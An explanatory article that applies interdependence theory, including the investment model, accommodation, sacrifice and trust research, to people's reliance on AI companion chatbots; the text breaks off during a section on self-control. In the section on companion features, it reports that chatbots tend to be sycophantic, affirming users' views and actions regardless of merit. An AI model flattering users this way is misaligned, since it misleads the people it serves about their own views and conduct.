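# What Interdependence Theory Predicts About Depending on AI Companions That Never Require Accommodation

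## Interdependence theory and AI companions

Interdependence theory is a social psychology theory about how two people affect each other's outcomes, and how that shapes what each of them does and feels. The psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley set it out in *The Social Psychology of Groups* (1959) and developed it in a second book in 1978. Relationship researchers have since used it to explain why people come to need a partner, why they stay, and why they make sacrifices for the partner's sake. AI companions are chatbots that people use for ongoing friendship or romance, or as someone to confide in, whether or not the maker intended that use. The theory is about what people get from a relationship and what they give up for it, and an AI companion may change both.

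A woman who lives with her partner and sees a few old friends might also talk to a chatbot most evenings. Her partner comes home tired and sometimes snaps at her. Her friends cancel plans and need her to listen to their troubles. The chatbot answers at any hour, never gets tired or hurt, and needs nothing from her. If she comes to rely on it, her other relationships could change in several ways. She might start to expect more of her partner than a person can give. She might need her partner less, and so try less hard. She might confide in the chatbot instead of her friends. Or she might become less able to let a rude remark pass. Interdependence theory has a term for each of the first three possibilities but not for the fourth, which concerns a skill.

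Thibaut and Kelley started from the work of Kurt Lewin, who explained behaviour by the person and the person's surroundings together. Gaines (2016), in *Personality and Close Relationship Processes*, describes how they extended this idea to pairs, so that the way two people interact depends on what each of them brings and on the situation they share. According to Finkel, Simpson and Eastwick (2017), in *The Psychology of Close Relationships*, interdependence theory began as a game-theoretic model of two-person interaction, and psychologists first applied it to close relationships in the 1970s. Finkel and colleagues single out two theories as especially influential in the field, interdependence theory and attachment theory, which concerns emotional bonds and the security people draw from them. Machia writes in *Introduction*, the opening of the edited volume *Interdependence, Interaction,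 and Close Relationships*, that the core of interdependence theory has not changed since 1959. Thibaut and Kelley wanted to begin with simple assumptions and add others only when they had to. As a result, the theory leaves some things unspecified, such as what people fundamentally want, and anyone who applies it to a new case has to fill them in.

### Outcomes, expectations and alternatives

The theory's basic quantity is the outcome a person gets from a relationship, which is the rewards of dealing with the other person minus the costs. Caryl Rusbult, the psychologist who did most to make the theory testable on couples, gave a formula for it in *Commitment and Satisfaction in Romantic Associations* (1980). Each attribute of a relationship, such as the partner's sense of humour, intelligence or looks, has a positive or negative value and an importance. The outcome is the sum of value times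 importance across all the attributes, with both numbers estimated by the person whose outcome it is.

People judge an outcome by comparing it with two standards, and much of the theory's usefulness comes from distinguishing between them.

The first is the comparison level, the outcome a person has come to expect from relationships in general. It comes from past relationships and from looking at how similar people are doing. Satisfaction is the gap:

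satisfaction = outcome − comparison level

So the same relationship can delight one person and disappoint another whose earlier partners were kinder. Gaines instead uses a definition in which people compare their relationship with what they feel they deserve, which is not quite the same as what they expect. Someone whose past relationships were bad may expect little and still feel entitled to better.

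The second standard, the comparison level for alternatives, is the best outcome the person believes is available outside the relationship. The alternative can be another partner, a circle of friends, family, casual dating or being alone, which Rusbult explicitly counted. The further the relationship's outcome exceeds this standard, the more the person needs the relationship, and this need is what "dependence" means in the theory.

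People can therefore be satisfied with a relationship without depending on it, and vice versa. Suppose the outcome of a relationship is 5. If the comparison level is 7 and the best alternative is worth 2, the person is dissatisfied (5 − 7 = −2) but dependent (5 − 2 = 3), so they stay and complain. If the comparison level is 3 and the best alternative is worth 6, the person is satisfied (5 − 3 = 2) but would do better elsewhere (5 − 6 = −1), so they may leave.

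Interdependence theory uses "dependence" without the everyday suggestion of weakness or addiction. *Research Project Descriptions*, a summary of Rusbult's work, calls it "a healthy reliance on the other", though "neutral" is probably a better word than "healthy" because the definition also covers unhealthy cases. *The Investment Model of Commitment Processes* (Rusbult, Agnew and Arriaga, 2011) describes earlier research on women at a shelter who had left violent partners. The quality of their alternatives and the amount they had invested in the relationship were strongly related to whether they remained committed and went back, while satisfaction had little or no effect. Psychologists had often attributed such returns to a disordered personality. According to the theory, these women were dependent because they had nowhere better to go and a great deal to lose.

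### Commitment and the investment model

Rusbult herself added the "great deal to lose" to the theory. In the 2011 chapter she recalled a road trip in the summer of 1976, after her first year of graduate school, when her travelling companion asked why people stick with their partners. She talked through Arizona and New Mexico about research on attraction, covering factors such as similar attitudes and good looks. At the Texas border, her companion asked the same question again. The research explained why people like each other but offered very little explanation of why they stay together.

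Thibaut and Kelley had part of the answer in dependence. But if people stayed only while the present relationship beat the alternatives, Rusbult and her co-authors reasoned, few relationships would last, since feelings ebb and attractive strangers turn up. Something else must hold people in place. Rusbult called it investments, meaning whatever a person has put into a relationship and would lose, or see lose value, if it ended. Some investments go in directly, such as time, emotional effort and personal disclosures. Others start outside the relationship and become tied to it, such as mutual friends, a shared home or shared memories. Rusbult (1983), in *A Longitudinal Test of the Investment Model*, gives the result as an equation, which in words reads:

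commitment = satisfaction + investments − alternatives

Commitment here has three parts: the intention to stay, a feeling of attachment, and a habit of taking the long view. Satisfaction, investments and poor alternatives make a person dependent, and commitment is the state of mind that develops from this dependence. The plus and minus signs in the equation show only the direction of each term's effect, and the size of the effect has to be estimated from data.

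In her 1980 paper, Rusbult measured both the relationship and the alternative against the same comparison level. Commitment therefore equals (outcome here − comparison level) + investments − (outcome elsewhere − comparison level), and the comparison level cancels. A person whose general expectations rise becomes less satisfied with their partner but also rates the alternatives lower by the same amount, so commitment does not change. Higher expectations weaken commitment only if they count against the present partner more than against the alternatives. The 1983 paper mentions "some complications involving comparison level" and sets them aside.

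Researchers have also had trouble measuring the comparison level. Rusbult left it out of both papers because she thought people could not separate what a relationship gives them from what they expect in general, although she noted that experiments that vary it do shift satisfaction. Gaines points out that the Investment Model Scale, a later questionnaire for the model, also omits it. *Comparison processes in social exchange networks (2010)* describes the same gap in research on power in exchange relationships, which it says is concerned almost exclusively with alternatives. A claim that something has raised people's expectations is therefore hard to check with the theory's usual instruments.

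The other terms have done better in tests. In the 1980 paper, 171 students imagined themselves as the main character of a story. In the women's version, Sarah is dating Robert, who has moved away, and another man, John, is interested in her. Rusbult varied how attractive John was, how far Robert had moved (60 miles or 1,000), and how much Sarah had invested: a month of dating, a year, or a year plus a job with Robert's father that she would feel bound to quit if she left him. When the couple had dated for a month and Robert lived near, commitment averaged 18.3 with an unattractive rival and 15.9 with an attractive one, on a scale that ran to 27. Larger investments raised commitment, but distance had no significant effect. The students were only imagining the dilemma, so their answers may overstate how loyal they would be in a real one.

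The 1983 study followed seventeen men and seventeen women at one American college, each in a new relationship. They filled in a questionnaire every 17 days for up to seven months, and ten of the relationships ended during the study. Commitment rose as satisfaction and investments rose and as alternatives got worse. The students whose partners left them are the best evidence for treating satisfaction and commitment as separate. Their satisfaction had grown relatively little, but their alternatives had got worse and they had kept investing heavily, a pattern Rusbult called entrapment.

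Costs mattered less than the theory would suggest. Satisfaction rose with rewards over those months, but changes in costs had no significant effect on it, and costs rose slightly among the students who stayed together. The 1980 studies did find that people with lower costs were more satisfied, but costs had a weak effect or none on commitment. The longitudinal study followed 34 students whose relationships were about four weeks old at the outset, so it cannot establish how costs work in a long marriage. Still, the pattern is a reason not to assume that low demands alone make people satisfied with a relationship or committed to it.

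### From the first impulse to the reply

The theory describes both why a person stays in a relationship and how partners behave when their interests conflict. The standard case is a rude remark. In *Accommodation Processes in Close Relationships* (Rusbult, Verette and colleagues, 1991), someone comes home after a hard day and cuts off the partner's attempt at conversation with "just be quiet for a while". The partner can mutter something sarcastic, or can shrug it off and ask how the day went.

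Rusbult and her co-authors sort responses to a partner's bad behaviour into four kinds. Voice (trying to talk the problem through) and loyalty (waiting in the hope that things improve) are constructive. Exit (leaving, shouting or making threats) and neglect (sulking, avoidance and letting things get worse) are destructive. Accommodation means holding back the urge to retaliate when a partner has behaved badly and responding constructively instead. A related idea, willingness to sacrifice, is the readiness to give up something one wants for the good of the partner or the relationship, whether or not the partner has behaved badly.

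To explain why people accommodate, Kelley and Thibaut distinguished two tables of outcomes. The given matrix lists what each person's options are worth to them based only on gut feeling and self-interest. The effective matrix lists what those options are worth after the person has weighed wider concerns, such as the partner's welfare, the future of the relationship or a promise to be supportive. People act on the effective matrix, and the shift to it from the given matrix is called the transformation of motivation.

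Wieselquist, Rusbult and colleagues (1999) use a couple called John and Mary as an example in *Commitment, Pro-Relationship Behavior, and Trust in Close Relationships*. The numbers here are added for illustration. Mary has said something rude. If John retaliates, he gets 3, because retaliating protects his pride, and Mary gets −2. If he replies constructively, he gets 1, because he has to tolerate the insult, and Mary gets 4. In the given matrix, John compares 3 with 1 and retaliates.

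Now suppose John cares about Mary's outcome, with a weight *w*. Retaliating is then worth 3 − 2*w* to him, and a constructive reply is worth 1 + 4*w*. He prefers the constructive reply when 1 + 4*w* > 3 − 2*w*, which simplifies to *w* > 1/3.

| John's reply | John's outcome | Mary's outcome | Worth to John if *w* = 0 | If *w* = 1/3 | If *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliate | 3 | −2 | 3 | 2⅓ | 1 |
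| Reply constructively | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2⅓ | 5 |

The threshold is one third because John gives up 2 points and Mary gains 6. To let the remark go, he has to value a point of hers at more than a third of a point of his own. A worse insult raises the threshold. If a constructive reply left John at −1, he would give up 4 points for Mary's 6 and would need a weight above two thirds.

Researchers in this tradition have named the orientations that correspond to different weights. With *w* at 0, John maximises his own outcome (MaxOwn), and with *w* at 1, he maximises the couple's total (MaxJoint). If he considers only Mary's outcome (MaxOther), he replies constructively however bad the result is for him. The weight can also be negative. At −1, John wants to do better than Mary (MaxRel). Retaliation is then worth 5 to him and kindness −3, so the transformation has made matters worse.

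Self-interest, as well as concern for the partner, can lead someone to reply constructively. Suppose Mary answers retaliation with a second insult, and John loses 3 points tomorrow as a result. If he counts tomorrow as much as today, retaliating gives him 3 − 3 = 0 points, and a constructive reply gives him 1. He therefore replies constructively even if he has no concern for Mary (*w* = 0). Someone who expects to be gone by next week doesn't have this reason.

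Wieselquist and colleagues give four reasons why a committed person should transform more readily. Such a person needs the relationship and has more to lose from harming it. They also take a long view, in which the partner may return the favour over the coming years. Attachment can make the partner's interests feel like their own, so that a sacrifice no longer feels like one. And committed partners may stop keeping count. Transformation need not be deliberate, because couples meet the same irritations repeatedly and a response they once chose can become a habit.

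Accommodation also helps build trust. When partners' interests coincide, good behaviour reveals little about whether they care for each other, because a selfish person would behave well too. When John swallows his pride against his own immediate interest, Mary has evidence that he cares about her, so she trusts him more. She then becomes more willing to depend on the relationship, grows more committed and accommodates more in turn. Wieselquist and her co-authors call this loop mutual cyclical growth. It depends on occasions when treating the other person well requires a sacrifice.

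The numbers in the scheme are a teaching device. Rusbult and colleagues concede in the 1991 paper that nobody can express the outcomes of a relationship in points or cash, and that given and effective matrices are extremely hard to observe. Researchers infer a transformation from how people behave under different conditions, as they did in the couples experiments of the 1990s. Chen (2024), in *Are there cross cultural differences in the transformation of motivation process*, notes that the theory assumes everyone's first impulse is self-centred, and asks whether that holds across cultures. Gaines raises a related doubt from attachment theory, which holds that people seek closeness even with someone who is behaving badly. If the first impulse is sometimes to make peace, a constructive reply does not prove that a transformation took place.

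### AI companions and the people who use them

Some AI companions come from dedicated apps. Axios, in *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps*, names Replika, Character.AI, Candy.AI and Nomi.AI, which offer conversation, role-play and a sense of continuity from one day to the next. On Replika, which launched in 2017, users choose the character's name, its avatar and whether it is a friend or a romantic partner. Some people use a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as a companion, though the companies behind them say such use is rare.

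Estimates of how many people use AI chatbots for companionship depend heavily on the question asked. Axios reported in 2026 on a survey in the United States and Britain by the independent researcher Walter Pasquarelli, in which nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 had some experience with AI chatbots for companionship. Fewer than 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond or attachment to an AI system, and no other age group had a higher rate. "Some experience" presumably includes people who tried it once out of curiosity. The smaller figure is the relevant one for a theory about dependence, but it doesn't measure how much people need the chatbot. *She's Like a Person but Better* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that Replika grew from 2 million users in early 2018 to over 30 million by August 2024, though such totals usually include people who signed up and then stopped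 using the product.

Manoli and her co-authors also surveyed 103 heavy users of Replika and 101 of ChatGPT, and interviewed 30 of them. All had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. When asked to rank sixteen possible roles for the chatbot, Replika users tended to put "friend" near the top and ChatGPT users "assistant". On a ten-point scale of love for the chatbot, Replika users averaged 6.6 and ChatGPT users 2.4. But some people had Replika help with their writing and some confided in ChatGPT, so the product's label is a poor guide to whether someone has an AI companion. The participants were enthusiasts, many of them recruited from online groups for the chatbots' users, so the study describes what attachment looks like but can't show how common it is.

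Four features of these chatbots matter for interdependence theory. The first two, constant availability and what Manoli and colleagues call "inexhaustible tolerance", are on their list of what drew users in. A human partner sleeps, works and runs out of patience. Both groups of users valued these inhuman qualities alongside humanlike ones such as emotional resonance and personal replies.

The third feature is affirmation. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, and a chatbot is sycophantic when it affirms a user's views and actions regardless of merit. Alex Cardinell, the chief executive of Nomi.AI, told Axios that sycophancy is the hardest problem in companion AI. The fourth feature is that the chatbot has no needs for the user to meet. It does not fall ill, lose a job or need to talk about family problems, so the user never has to give up an evening to support it.

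An AI companion still has costs. Subscriptions cost money, and the people Manoli and her co-authors interviewed struggled to reconcile their attachment with what others think of it. The four features are also not equally fixed. Sara Megan Kay, who has written about her Replika "husband" Jack since 2022, told Axios that he is agreeable by nature but does tell her no, and that they enjoy talking out their disagreements. AI companies are also working on chatbots that push back more. Later products may well affirm users less, but they will probably still be constantly available and have no needs.

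## Studies of accommodation and sacrifice in human couples

Couples researchers have most closely studied people whose partners have behaved badly or want something inconvenient, a position that someone talking to a tolerant chatbot with no needs is rarely in. Rusbult and colleagues began their 1991 paper on accommodation from the premise that all partners eventually behave badly. That paper, a 1997 paper on sacrifice and a 1999 paper on trust came from overlapping teams based largely at the University of North Carolina. They are the main support for interdependence theory's account of why people tolerate a partner's bad behavior and give up things they want for the partner's sake. In that account, people who need a relationship become committed to it, committed people accommodate and sacrifice, and their partners come to trust them as a result. The evidence is much stronger for some of these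 links than for others.

### The four responses to bad behaviour

Exit, voice and loyalty come from Albert Hirschman's work on how people react when an organisation they belong to declines. Rusbult added neglect after studying how couples respond to dissatisfaction. The four responses differ in whether they help or harm the relationship, and in whether the person acts on the problem or lets it continue.

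| | Constructive | Destructive |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Voice: discussing the problem, suggesting solutions, seeking help | Exit: leaving, threatening to leave, screaming, hitting |
| Passive | Loyalty: waiting and hoping, defending the partner against criticism | Neglect: ignoring the partner, avoiding discussion, complaining about unrelated things |

"Constructive" here means good for the relationship, which may not be good for the person. Leaving a violent partner, for example, counts as exit, a destructive response in this scheme, but it may be the right choice.

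In earlier research, Rusbult and her co-authors had found that distress in a couple was linked far more reliably to destructive responses than to a lack of constructive ones. They called this a "good-manners" model because avoiding insults seemed to matter more than being kind. They also found that how people replied to a destructive act mattered more than how they replied to a friendly one. They therefore set out to explain why some people hold back after an insult and others don't.

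### Looking for the first impulse

The theory assumes an impulse to retaliate, which nobody can observe directly. Rusbult and colleagues tried to observe it more directly by removing the reasons a person might have for behaving well.

In their first study, 25 students imagined that an acquaintance had been rude to them. In one scenario, they had unknowingly bought the last of the shrimp on sale at a seafood counter, and the acquaintance angrily called this nasty and unfair. One group said how they would respond. A second group did the same, but also had to imagine that the acquaintance wouldn't be angry or hurt whatever they did, and that their response wouldn't affect what anyone thought of them, including themselves. On a scale from 0 to 8, the second group rated destructive responses at 3.04 on average, compared with 1.11 for the first group, and constructive responses at 3.86, compared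 with 5.31. Someone who snaps at a chatbot is in a similar position to the second group, except that snapping may still affect what they think of themselves.

In the second study, 144 students read about rude behaviour from someone they knew by sight, had dated a couple of times, had dated for months, or were engaged to. Constructive responses rose steadily with closeness, from 3.44 to 4.87, and destructive ones fell from 2.76 to 1.89.

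Both results fit the theory, but they show a shift towards retaliation without establishing that people's first impulse is to retaliate. Even with every social reason removed, the students rated constructive responses as slightly more likely than destructive ones, and the same was true when near-strangers were rude. The two sets of questions may not be strictly comparable, so this doesn't prove that the first impulse is friendly. Rusbult and colleagues called the test relatively weak, because the students were role-playing and may have reported stereotypes about how couples ought to behave.

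Wieselquist and colleagues (1999) describe experiments that provide somewhat better evidence. People with plenty of time to react to a partner's bad behaviour responded more constructively than people who had to react quickly, but only in situations that required a transformation of motivation. This suggests that holding back takes some thought, at least in the populations studied. Chen's cross-cultural question, whether everyone's first impulse is self-centred, remains open. More than nine in ten students in the first two studies were White, and all attended the same American university.

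### Commitment and accommodation

To find out who accommodates, Rusbult and colleagues ran three surveys of 498 students in dating relationships, which had lasted 16 months on average. The students rated how often they responded in each of the four ways when, for example, their partner yelled at them. In two of the surveys, students also described their likely reactions in their own words, and judges coded the answers. The table gives the correlations, which can range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no association.

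| | Destructive reactions, ratings | Destructive reactions, own words | Constructive reactions, ratings | Constructive reactions, own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | −.50 | −.37 | .14 | .33 |
| Satisfaction | −.48 | −.34 | .16 | .35 |
| Investments | −.30 | −.21 | .11 | .19 |
| Quality of alternatives | .27 | .29 | −.07 | −.24 |
| Comparison level | −.17 | −.18 | .04 | .19 |

Committed students retaliated less, and those with attractive alternatives retaliated more. On the rating scales, commitment was much more closely related to not behaving destructively than to behaving constructively, as expected under the good-manners model.

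The theory also implies that commitment mediates the other effects, so good alternatives, for example, should reduce accommodation mainly because they reduce commitment. Rusbult and colleagues tested whether each of the other factors still predicted accommodation after controlling for commitment. The number of associations that were statistically significant or close to it fell from 37 of 54 to 17. When they controlled for satisfaction instead, 26 remained. Commitment was therefore the better mediator, but only a partial one, because satisfaction, alternatives and a habit of seeing things from the partner's side still had some independent association with accommodation. Commitment gives a person a reason to hold back, but self-control also affects whether they manage to do so.

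Only a person's own level of commitment predicted how they behaved, and being more committed than their partner made little difference. Rusbult and colleagues had expected the more committed partner to accommodate more. If this holds up, people don't decide how much to put up with by comparing their commitment with their partner's.

Students with a high comparison level, meaning that they expected a lot from relationships, accommodated more and were more satisfied and committed. The prediction was that they would be harder to satisfy and less willing to accommodate. Rusbult and colleagues suggest that high expectations may fulfil themselves, or that being in a good relationship raises them. The measure was also poor, because answers to its three questions were not very consistent with one another. Still, anyone who argues that AI companions damage human relationships by raising expectations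 needs to account for this finding. High expectations that a person brings to a relationship, or forms within it, may work differently from those raised by comparison with something outside it.

All three surveys relied on students' self-reports, so the sixth study observed 41 dating couples in a two-hour laboratory session. Each couple re-enacted a recent argument on tape. The partners also played games for points in separate rooms, where the experimenter falsely told each of them that the other had made hostile moves. People who described themselves as accommodating generally behaved that way in both tasks, but behavior depended heavily on the setting. In the taped arguments, partners answered 61% of destructive acts constructively and 11% destructively, and did not react to the rest. In the games, where they could not see or hear each other, they retaliated against an average of 2.45 out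 of four hostile moves. They may have retaliated because only points were at stake, but the contrast suggests that accommodation depends partly on the partner's presence.

### What commitment depends on

The investment model, Rusbult's account of what commitment depends on, is by far the best-tested part of the theory. *Commitment and its theorized determinants* (Le and Agnew, 2003) pooled 52 studies with 11,582 participants and found that satisfaction, investments and alternatives each correlated significantly with commitment. *Commitment in relationships* (Tran, Judge and Kashima) extended the analysis to 202 samples and 50,427 people, using data collected between 1980 and early 2016.

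With samples this large, the correlations are very unlikely to be due to chance, but pooling studies can't show what causes them. Unattractive alternatives may strengthen commitment, and commitment may also make alternatives look worse, because committed people may stop noticing attractive strangers. To find out whether a new alternative would weaken commitment, researchers have to introduce one.

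### Giving things up for a partner

In *Willingness to Sacrifice in Close Relationships*, Van Lange, Rusbult and colleagues (1997) studied sacrifice between partners. In a typical case, one partner gets a job offer in a town the other dislikes, or wants company at a play the other would find dull. They distinguish passive sacrifice, which is giving up something enjoyable, from active sacrifice, which is doing something unpleasant.

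Van Lange and colleagues also distinguish sacrifice from cost. A cost is any unpleasant part of the relationship, such as a partner's careless driving, whereas a sacrifice is something a person does, and it need not feel unpleasant. Earlier questionnaires had often mixed the two. Van Lange and colleagues think this may be why studies of costs had produced inconsistent results, including Rusbult's 1983 finding of no effect.

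In the experiment, Van Lange and colleagues asked 101 students to imagine themselves in a four-month relationship. They varied how satisfying it was, how much the student had invested in it, and whether the student had recently met someone else who was attractive and easy to talk to. Students with the attractive alternative were less committed (a correlation of −.31 with the manipulation) and less willing to sacrifice (−.22). The effect on sacrifice was significant only for giving things up, not for doing unpleasant things for the relationship. Because the researchers assigned the alternatives at random, the direction of cause is clear, which is rare in this literature. But the students were only predicting what they would do, and the alternative was another possible partner, not a friend or a confidant.

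The other five studies examined real relationships. In most of them, people listed their three or four most important activities, such as a career, a religion or playing football. They then imagined that each activity had become incompatible with the relationship and said which they would give up. Averaged over all six studies, willingness to sacrifice correlated .53 with commitment, .42 with satisfaction, .32 with investments and −.30 with the quality of alternatives. As with accommodation, the last three added almost nothing to the prediction once commitment was known.

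Three of the studies asked whether people would consider ending the relationship to keep the activity. Because the intention to stay is part of commitment, that wording could itself produce the .53. But the link was at least as strong where the question was about giving up the activity (.66 among the students with imagined partners and .59 among married couples).

Another objection is that people may not make the sacrifices they say they would, so Van Lange and colleagues also had 45 dating couples step up and down a stair. Each person first did so for 60 seconds at a comfortable speed, supposedly to measure their heart rate, and averaged about 13 steps. In a second 60-second round, every step beyond their first total earned their partner ten cents, and the average rose to 21. The number of extra steps correlated .31 with commitment and .36 with stated willingness to sacrifice, while the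 number of steps in the first round, which earned nothing, was unrelated to either. Exercising to earn a partner about eighty cents is a much smaller sacrifice than moving house for a partner's career, but the result shows that answers to the questionnaire are somewhat related to behaviour.

Two of the studies followed people over time. One contacted 87 students again after six to nine weeks, by which time nine of their relationships had ended. The students who had been less willing to sacrifice were more likely to have broken up, but willingness did not help predict breakups once commitment was taken into account. The other followed 64 married couples over three rounds, six to eight months apart. More committed spouses became more willing to sacrifice from one round to the next, as the theory predicts, but the effect was modest.

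The studies also measured how well couples were getting on, using a standard questionnaire that covered intimacy and shared activities, among other topics. Couples who were more willing to sacrifice got on better (a correlation of .46), and a small part of this association remained after controlling for commitment. Van Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the cause and effect could be reversed, with people becoming more selfish as their relationship gets worse.

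The researchers measured willingness to sacrifice rather than counting sacrifices because two people whose wishes nearly always coincide will make few sacrifices, however devoted they are. A count would rank them below a couple who argue constantly and take turns giving in. This distinction matters when a partner is undemanding. Someone can be very willing to sacrifice without ever having to, but other people can't see that willingness until an occasion arises.

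### How a costly act builds trust

Wieselquist and colleagues made such occasions central to their account of trust. They define trust as expecting a particular partner to be kind and to respond to one's needs, and divide it into three parts. Predictability is the belief that the partner behaves consistently. Dependability is the belief that the partner is honest and reliable. Faith is the conviction that the partner's care is not motivated by personal gain.

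Faith is the hardest to come by, and a calculation shows why, with numbers added here for illustration. Suppose Mary thinks it equally likely that John cares about her and that he is just looking after himself. If both of them want to see the same film, John will go along either way, so his going tells her nothing and the probability that he cares stays at 50%. Then Mary's mother falls ill on the day of a match for which John has tickets. A caring John would miss the match 80% of the time, and a selfish John 20% of the time. If he misses it, the probability that he cares becomes

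(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

A second sacrifice of the same kind would raise it to 94%. If John had gone to the match the first time, it would have dropped to 20%.

Wieselquist and colleagues call occasions like the match "diagnostic situations". If Mary never fell ill, had a bad day or wanted anything that clashed with John's wishes, he might care for her just as much, but he would have no way of showing it. He might also know less about his own commitment, which Van Lange and colleagues suggest people partly infer from what they have given up. John's sacrifice could therefore make him more committed and Mary more trusting.

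An AI companion removes occasions for accommodation and sacrifice on both sides, because it has no needs and gives up nothing when it is patient at three in the morning. People can still come to see it as predictable, and perhaps as dependable. By this argument, its good behaviour is not the kind of evidence that supports faith, though users may come to have faith in it anyway.

To test the model, Wieselquist and colleagues followed 53 dating couples for about ten weeks and 65 married couples for a year. Each partner reported on their own behaviour and on the other's. This improves on surveys of individuals, because one person's rosy outlook can't produce agreement between two people. Partners agreed to a fair extent, as people's reports of how much they accommodated correlated around .5 with their partners' reports. One partner's commitment was also associated with the other's trust, with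 coefficients of .43 in the dating couples and .46 in the married couples.

Trust was much more strongly associated with seeing a partner as accommodating (coefficients of .72 and .62) than with seeing a partner as willing to sacrifice (.27). Couples often deal with rude remarks, so they presumably have plenty of evidence about how the other person responds to them, but they mostly have to guess whether a partner would give up a career.

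Wieselquist and colleagues found all 13 links that the model predicts when they compared measurements taken at the same time. But the model describes a cycle in which one person's accommodation should increase the other's trust over the following months, and the evidence for such changes was thin. When the researchers controlled for people's starting levels, nine of the 13 links were at least marginally significant, but only two reached the conventional 5% level, even with one-tailed tests, which are easier to pass. A partner's accommodation did not clearly predict a later rise in trust in either sample.

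The researchers attribute this to the fact that people's trust hardly changed between measurements, which left little change to explain. That is plausible, because most of the couples were well past the stage at which trust forms, and those who broke up dropped out of the data. A study of new couples would be a better test. The data show that commitment, accommodation and trust occur together in the same couples, which is consistent with the cycle but does not establish it.

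The three papers are also not fully independent. The dating couples in the trust study came from the same project as the couples who climbed the stair, and its married couples came from the same project as those in the sacrifice study. The agreement between the papers therefore partly reflects different analyses of the same people.

### When giving way does harm

Later research has paid more attention to the downsides of accommodation and sacrifice for the person who gives way. The largest analysis, *The link between sacrifice and relational and personal well-being* (2020), combined 82 data sets covering 32,053 people and separated four aspects of sacrifice that earlier work had often treated as one. People who were willing to sacrifice had better relationships and greater personal well-being, with correlations between .09 and .27. People who made more sacrifices had slightly lower personal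 well-being (−.07). Those who were satisfied with their sacrifices did better, as did their partners, and those who found them burdensome did worse.

A correlation of −.07 is tiny, and it may not mean that sacrificing makes people unhappy. According to *A systematic review of relationship sacrifices from 2002 to 2021*, most studies use fixed-answer questionnaires that emphasise how often people sacrifice. People who sacrifice often may simply have partners whose wishes clash with theirs, or who ask for a lot. Van Lange and colleagues had tried to avoid this confusion by measuring willingness to sacrifice. Even so, the result weakens any simple claim that people need more sacrifice in their lives. In their review *Sacrifices*, Righetti, Visserman and Impett conclude that sacrifice can take a toll on the giver and has both benefits and drawbacks even for the recipient.

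People's reasons for giving way seem to matter. Impett et al. (2013) describe an earlier finding that people felt better and had less conflict on days when they sacrificed for approach goals, such as making a partner happy. They felt worse and had more conflict on days when they sacrificed for avoidance goals, such as preventing a quarrel. These are day-to-day associations, and a tense day could well cause both the quarrel and the motive to avoid it.

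People also view a sacrifice more positively when they see their partner as understanding and caring, according to *Perceived partner responsiveness fosters more positive appraisals of relational sacrifices* (Visserman et al., 2022). In one study, Visserman and colleagues had 548 people with partners imagine making a sacrifice, and varied how understanding and caring the partner seemed. They also followed 126 couples in the laboratory and in daily life.

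The most serious problem arises with a partner who keeps behaving badly. In *The Doormat Effect*, Luchies, Finkel and colleagues (2010) used two longitudinal studies and two experiments to study forgiveness, which is closely related to accommodation. They argue that forgiving someone strengthens self-respect if that person has signalled that the forgiver will be safe and valued in future, for instance by making amends, and that without such a signal, forgiving erodes both self-respect and the clarity of the forgiver's sense of who they are. In their data from the first five years of marriage, the link between forgiving a spouse and how self-respect later changed depended on what the spouse was like.

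An earlier study of marriages appears to conflict with this finding. *Self-Respect and Pro-Relationship Behavior in Marital Relationships* (Kumashiro, Finkel and Rusbult, 2002) found that people with more self-respect accommodated and forgave more, and that their partners did too. Both findings could hold if most spouses usually make amends, because accommodation would then help in the average marriage and do harm in the worst ones. Self-respect could also be the cause, if secure people find it easier to let a remark go. In either case, a measure that only counts how often people accommodate will give high scores both to someone in a good marriage and to someone whose partner mistreats them. A drop in accommodation after someone starts using an AI companion could therefore mean that they have become less considerate, or that they have stopped tolerating behaviour that was harming them.

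## Whether practice builds the ability to accommodate

People may also accommodate less because they have become worse at it. Someone can be committed to a partner, intend to ignore the next rude remark, and still snap when it comes. Interdependence theory explains the intention, because commitment gives people reasons to hold back, but it doesn't explain how well they carry it out.

Suppose John wants to let 80% of Mary's rude remarks pass, and manages it 80% of the time when he wants to. He then accommodates 64% of the time. That drops to 48% if he comes to care less and wants to let only 60% pass, or if he cares as much as ever but manages it only 60% of the time. A researcher who counted his replies couldn't tell which change had happened.

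According to the ability prediction, people who rarely need to accommodate get worse at it. That could only happen if accommodation depends partly on ability and the ability depends on practice. The evidence that ability matters is fairly good, but the evidence on practice comes mostly from research on general self-control, and much of it has held up badly.

### Self-control and accommodation

Psychologists define self-control as the ability to override an impulse and do something else. In *Self-control and accommodation in close relationships*, Finkel and Campbell (2001) tested whether it helps people accommodate a romantic partner. In a pilot study and three further studies, they found that people with more self-control as a lasting trait were more accommodating. In the last study, self-control still had a significant effect after they accounted for commitment. Self-control therefore seems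 to be part of the reason two equally committed people can differ in how often they hold back.

Two of the studies also examined momentary lapses, one by asking participants to recall past events and the other through a laboratory experiment. In both, people were less likely to accommodate when their self-control was depleted, meaning they had recently used a lot of it on something else.

Later researchers measured self-control with laboratory tasks, which don't rely on people's opinions of their own willpower. In one common task, people see a word such as "green" printed in a different colour and have to name that colour. *The Effects of Self-Regulatory Strength, Content, and Strategies on Close Relationships* (Luchies, Finkel and Fitzsimons, 2011) describes a study that followed people for five weeks after someone had betrayed them. Everyone became more forgiving for the first two weeks.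 After that, only those who had done well on a self-control task kept becoming more forgiving. The link between self-control and forgiveness was strongest for serious offences, which presumably take more effort to forgive.

These are associations, and psychologists have not settled what self-control consists of. Wenzel, Friese and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Resistance*, point out that researchers often equate it with resisting temptation, but it may also involve minimizing conflicts between desires and goals. By the same reasoning, people with a lot of self-control might accommodate more because they avoid heated exchanges, not because they are better at restraining themselves.

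Self-control helps a partner only if the person wants to use it to hold back. A researcher quoted in PsyPost's *Contrary to popular belief, new psychology paper argues aggression isn't always tied* (2023) warns that self-control training could increase aggression in people who want to hurt others but lack the discipline to do it effectively.

### Two weeks of brushing with the wrong hand

In *Self-Regulatory Failure and Intimate Partner Violence Perpetration* (2009), Finkel, DeWall and colleagues applied the same reasoning to violence. They asked 251 students to recall their worst argument with a romantic partner. About half had felt a violent impulse but far fewer had acted on it, so most of those who felt one must have overridden it or let it fade.

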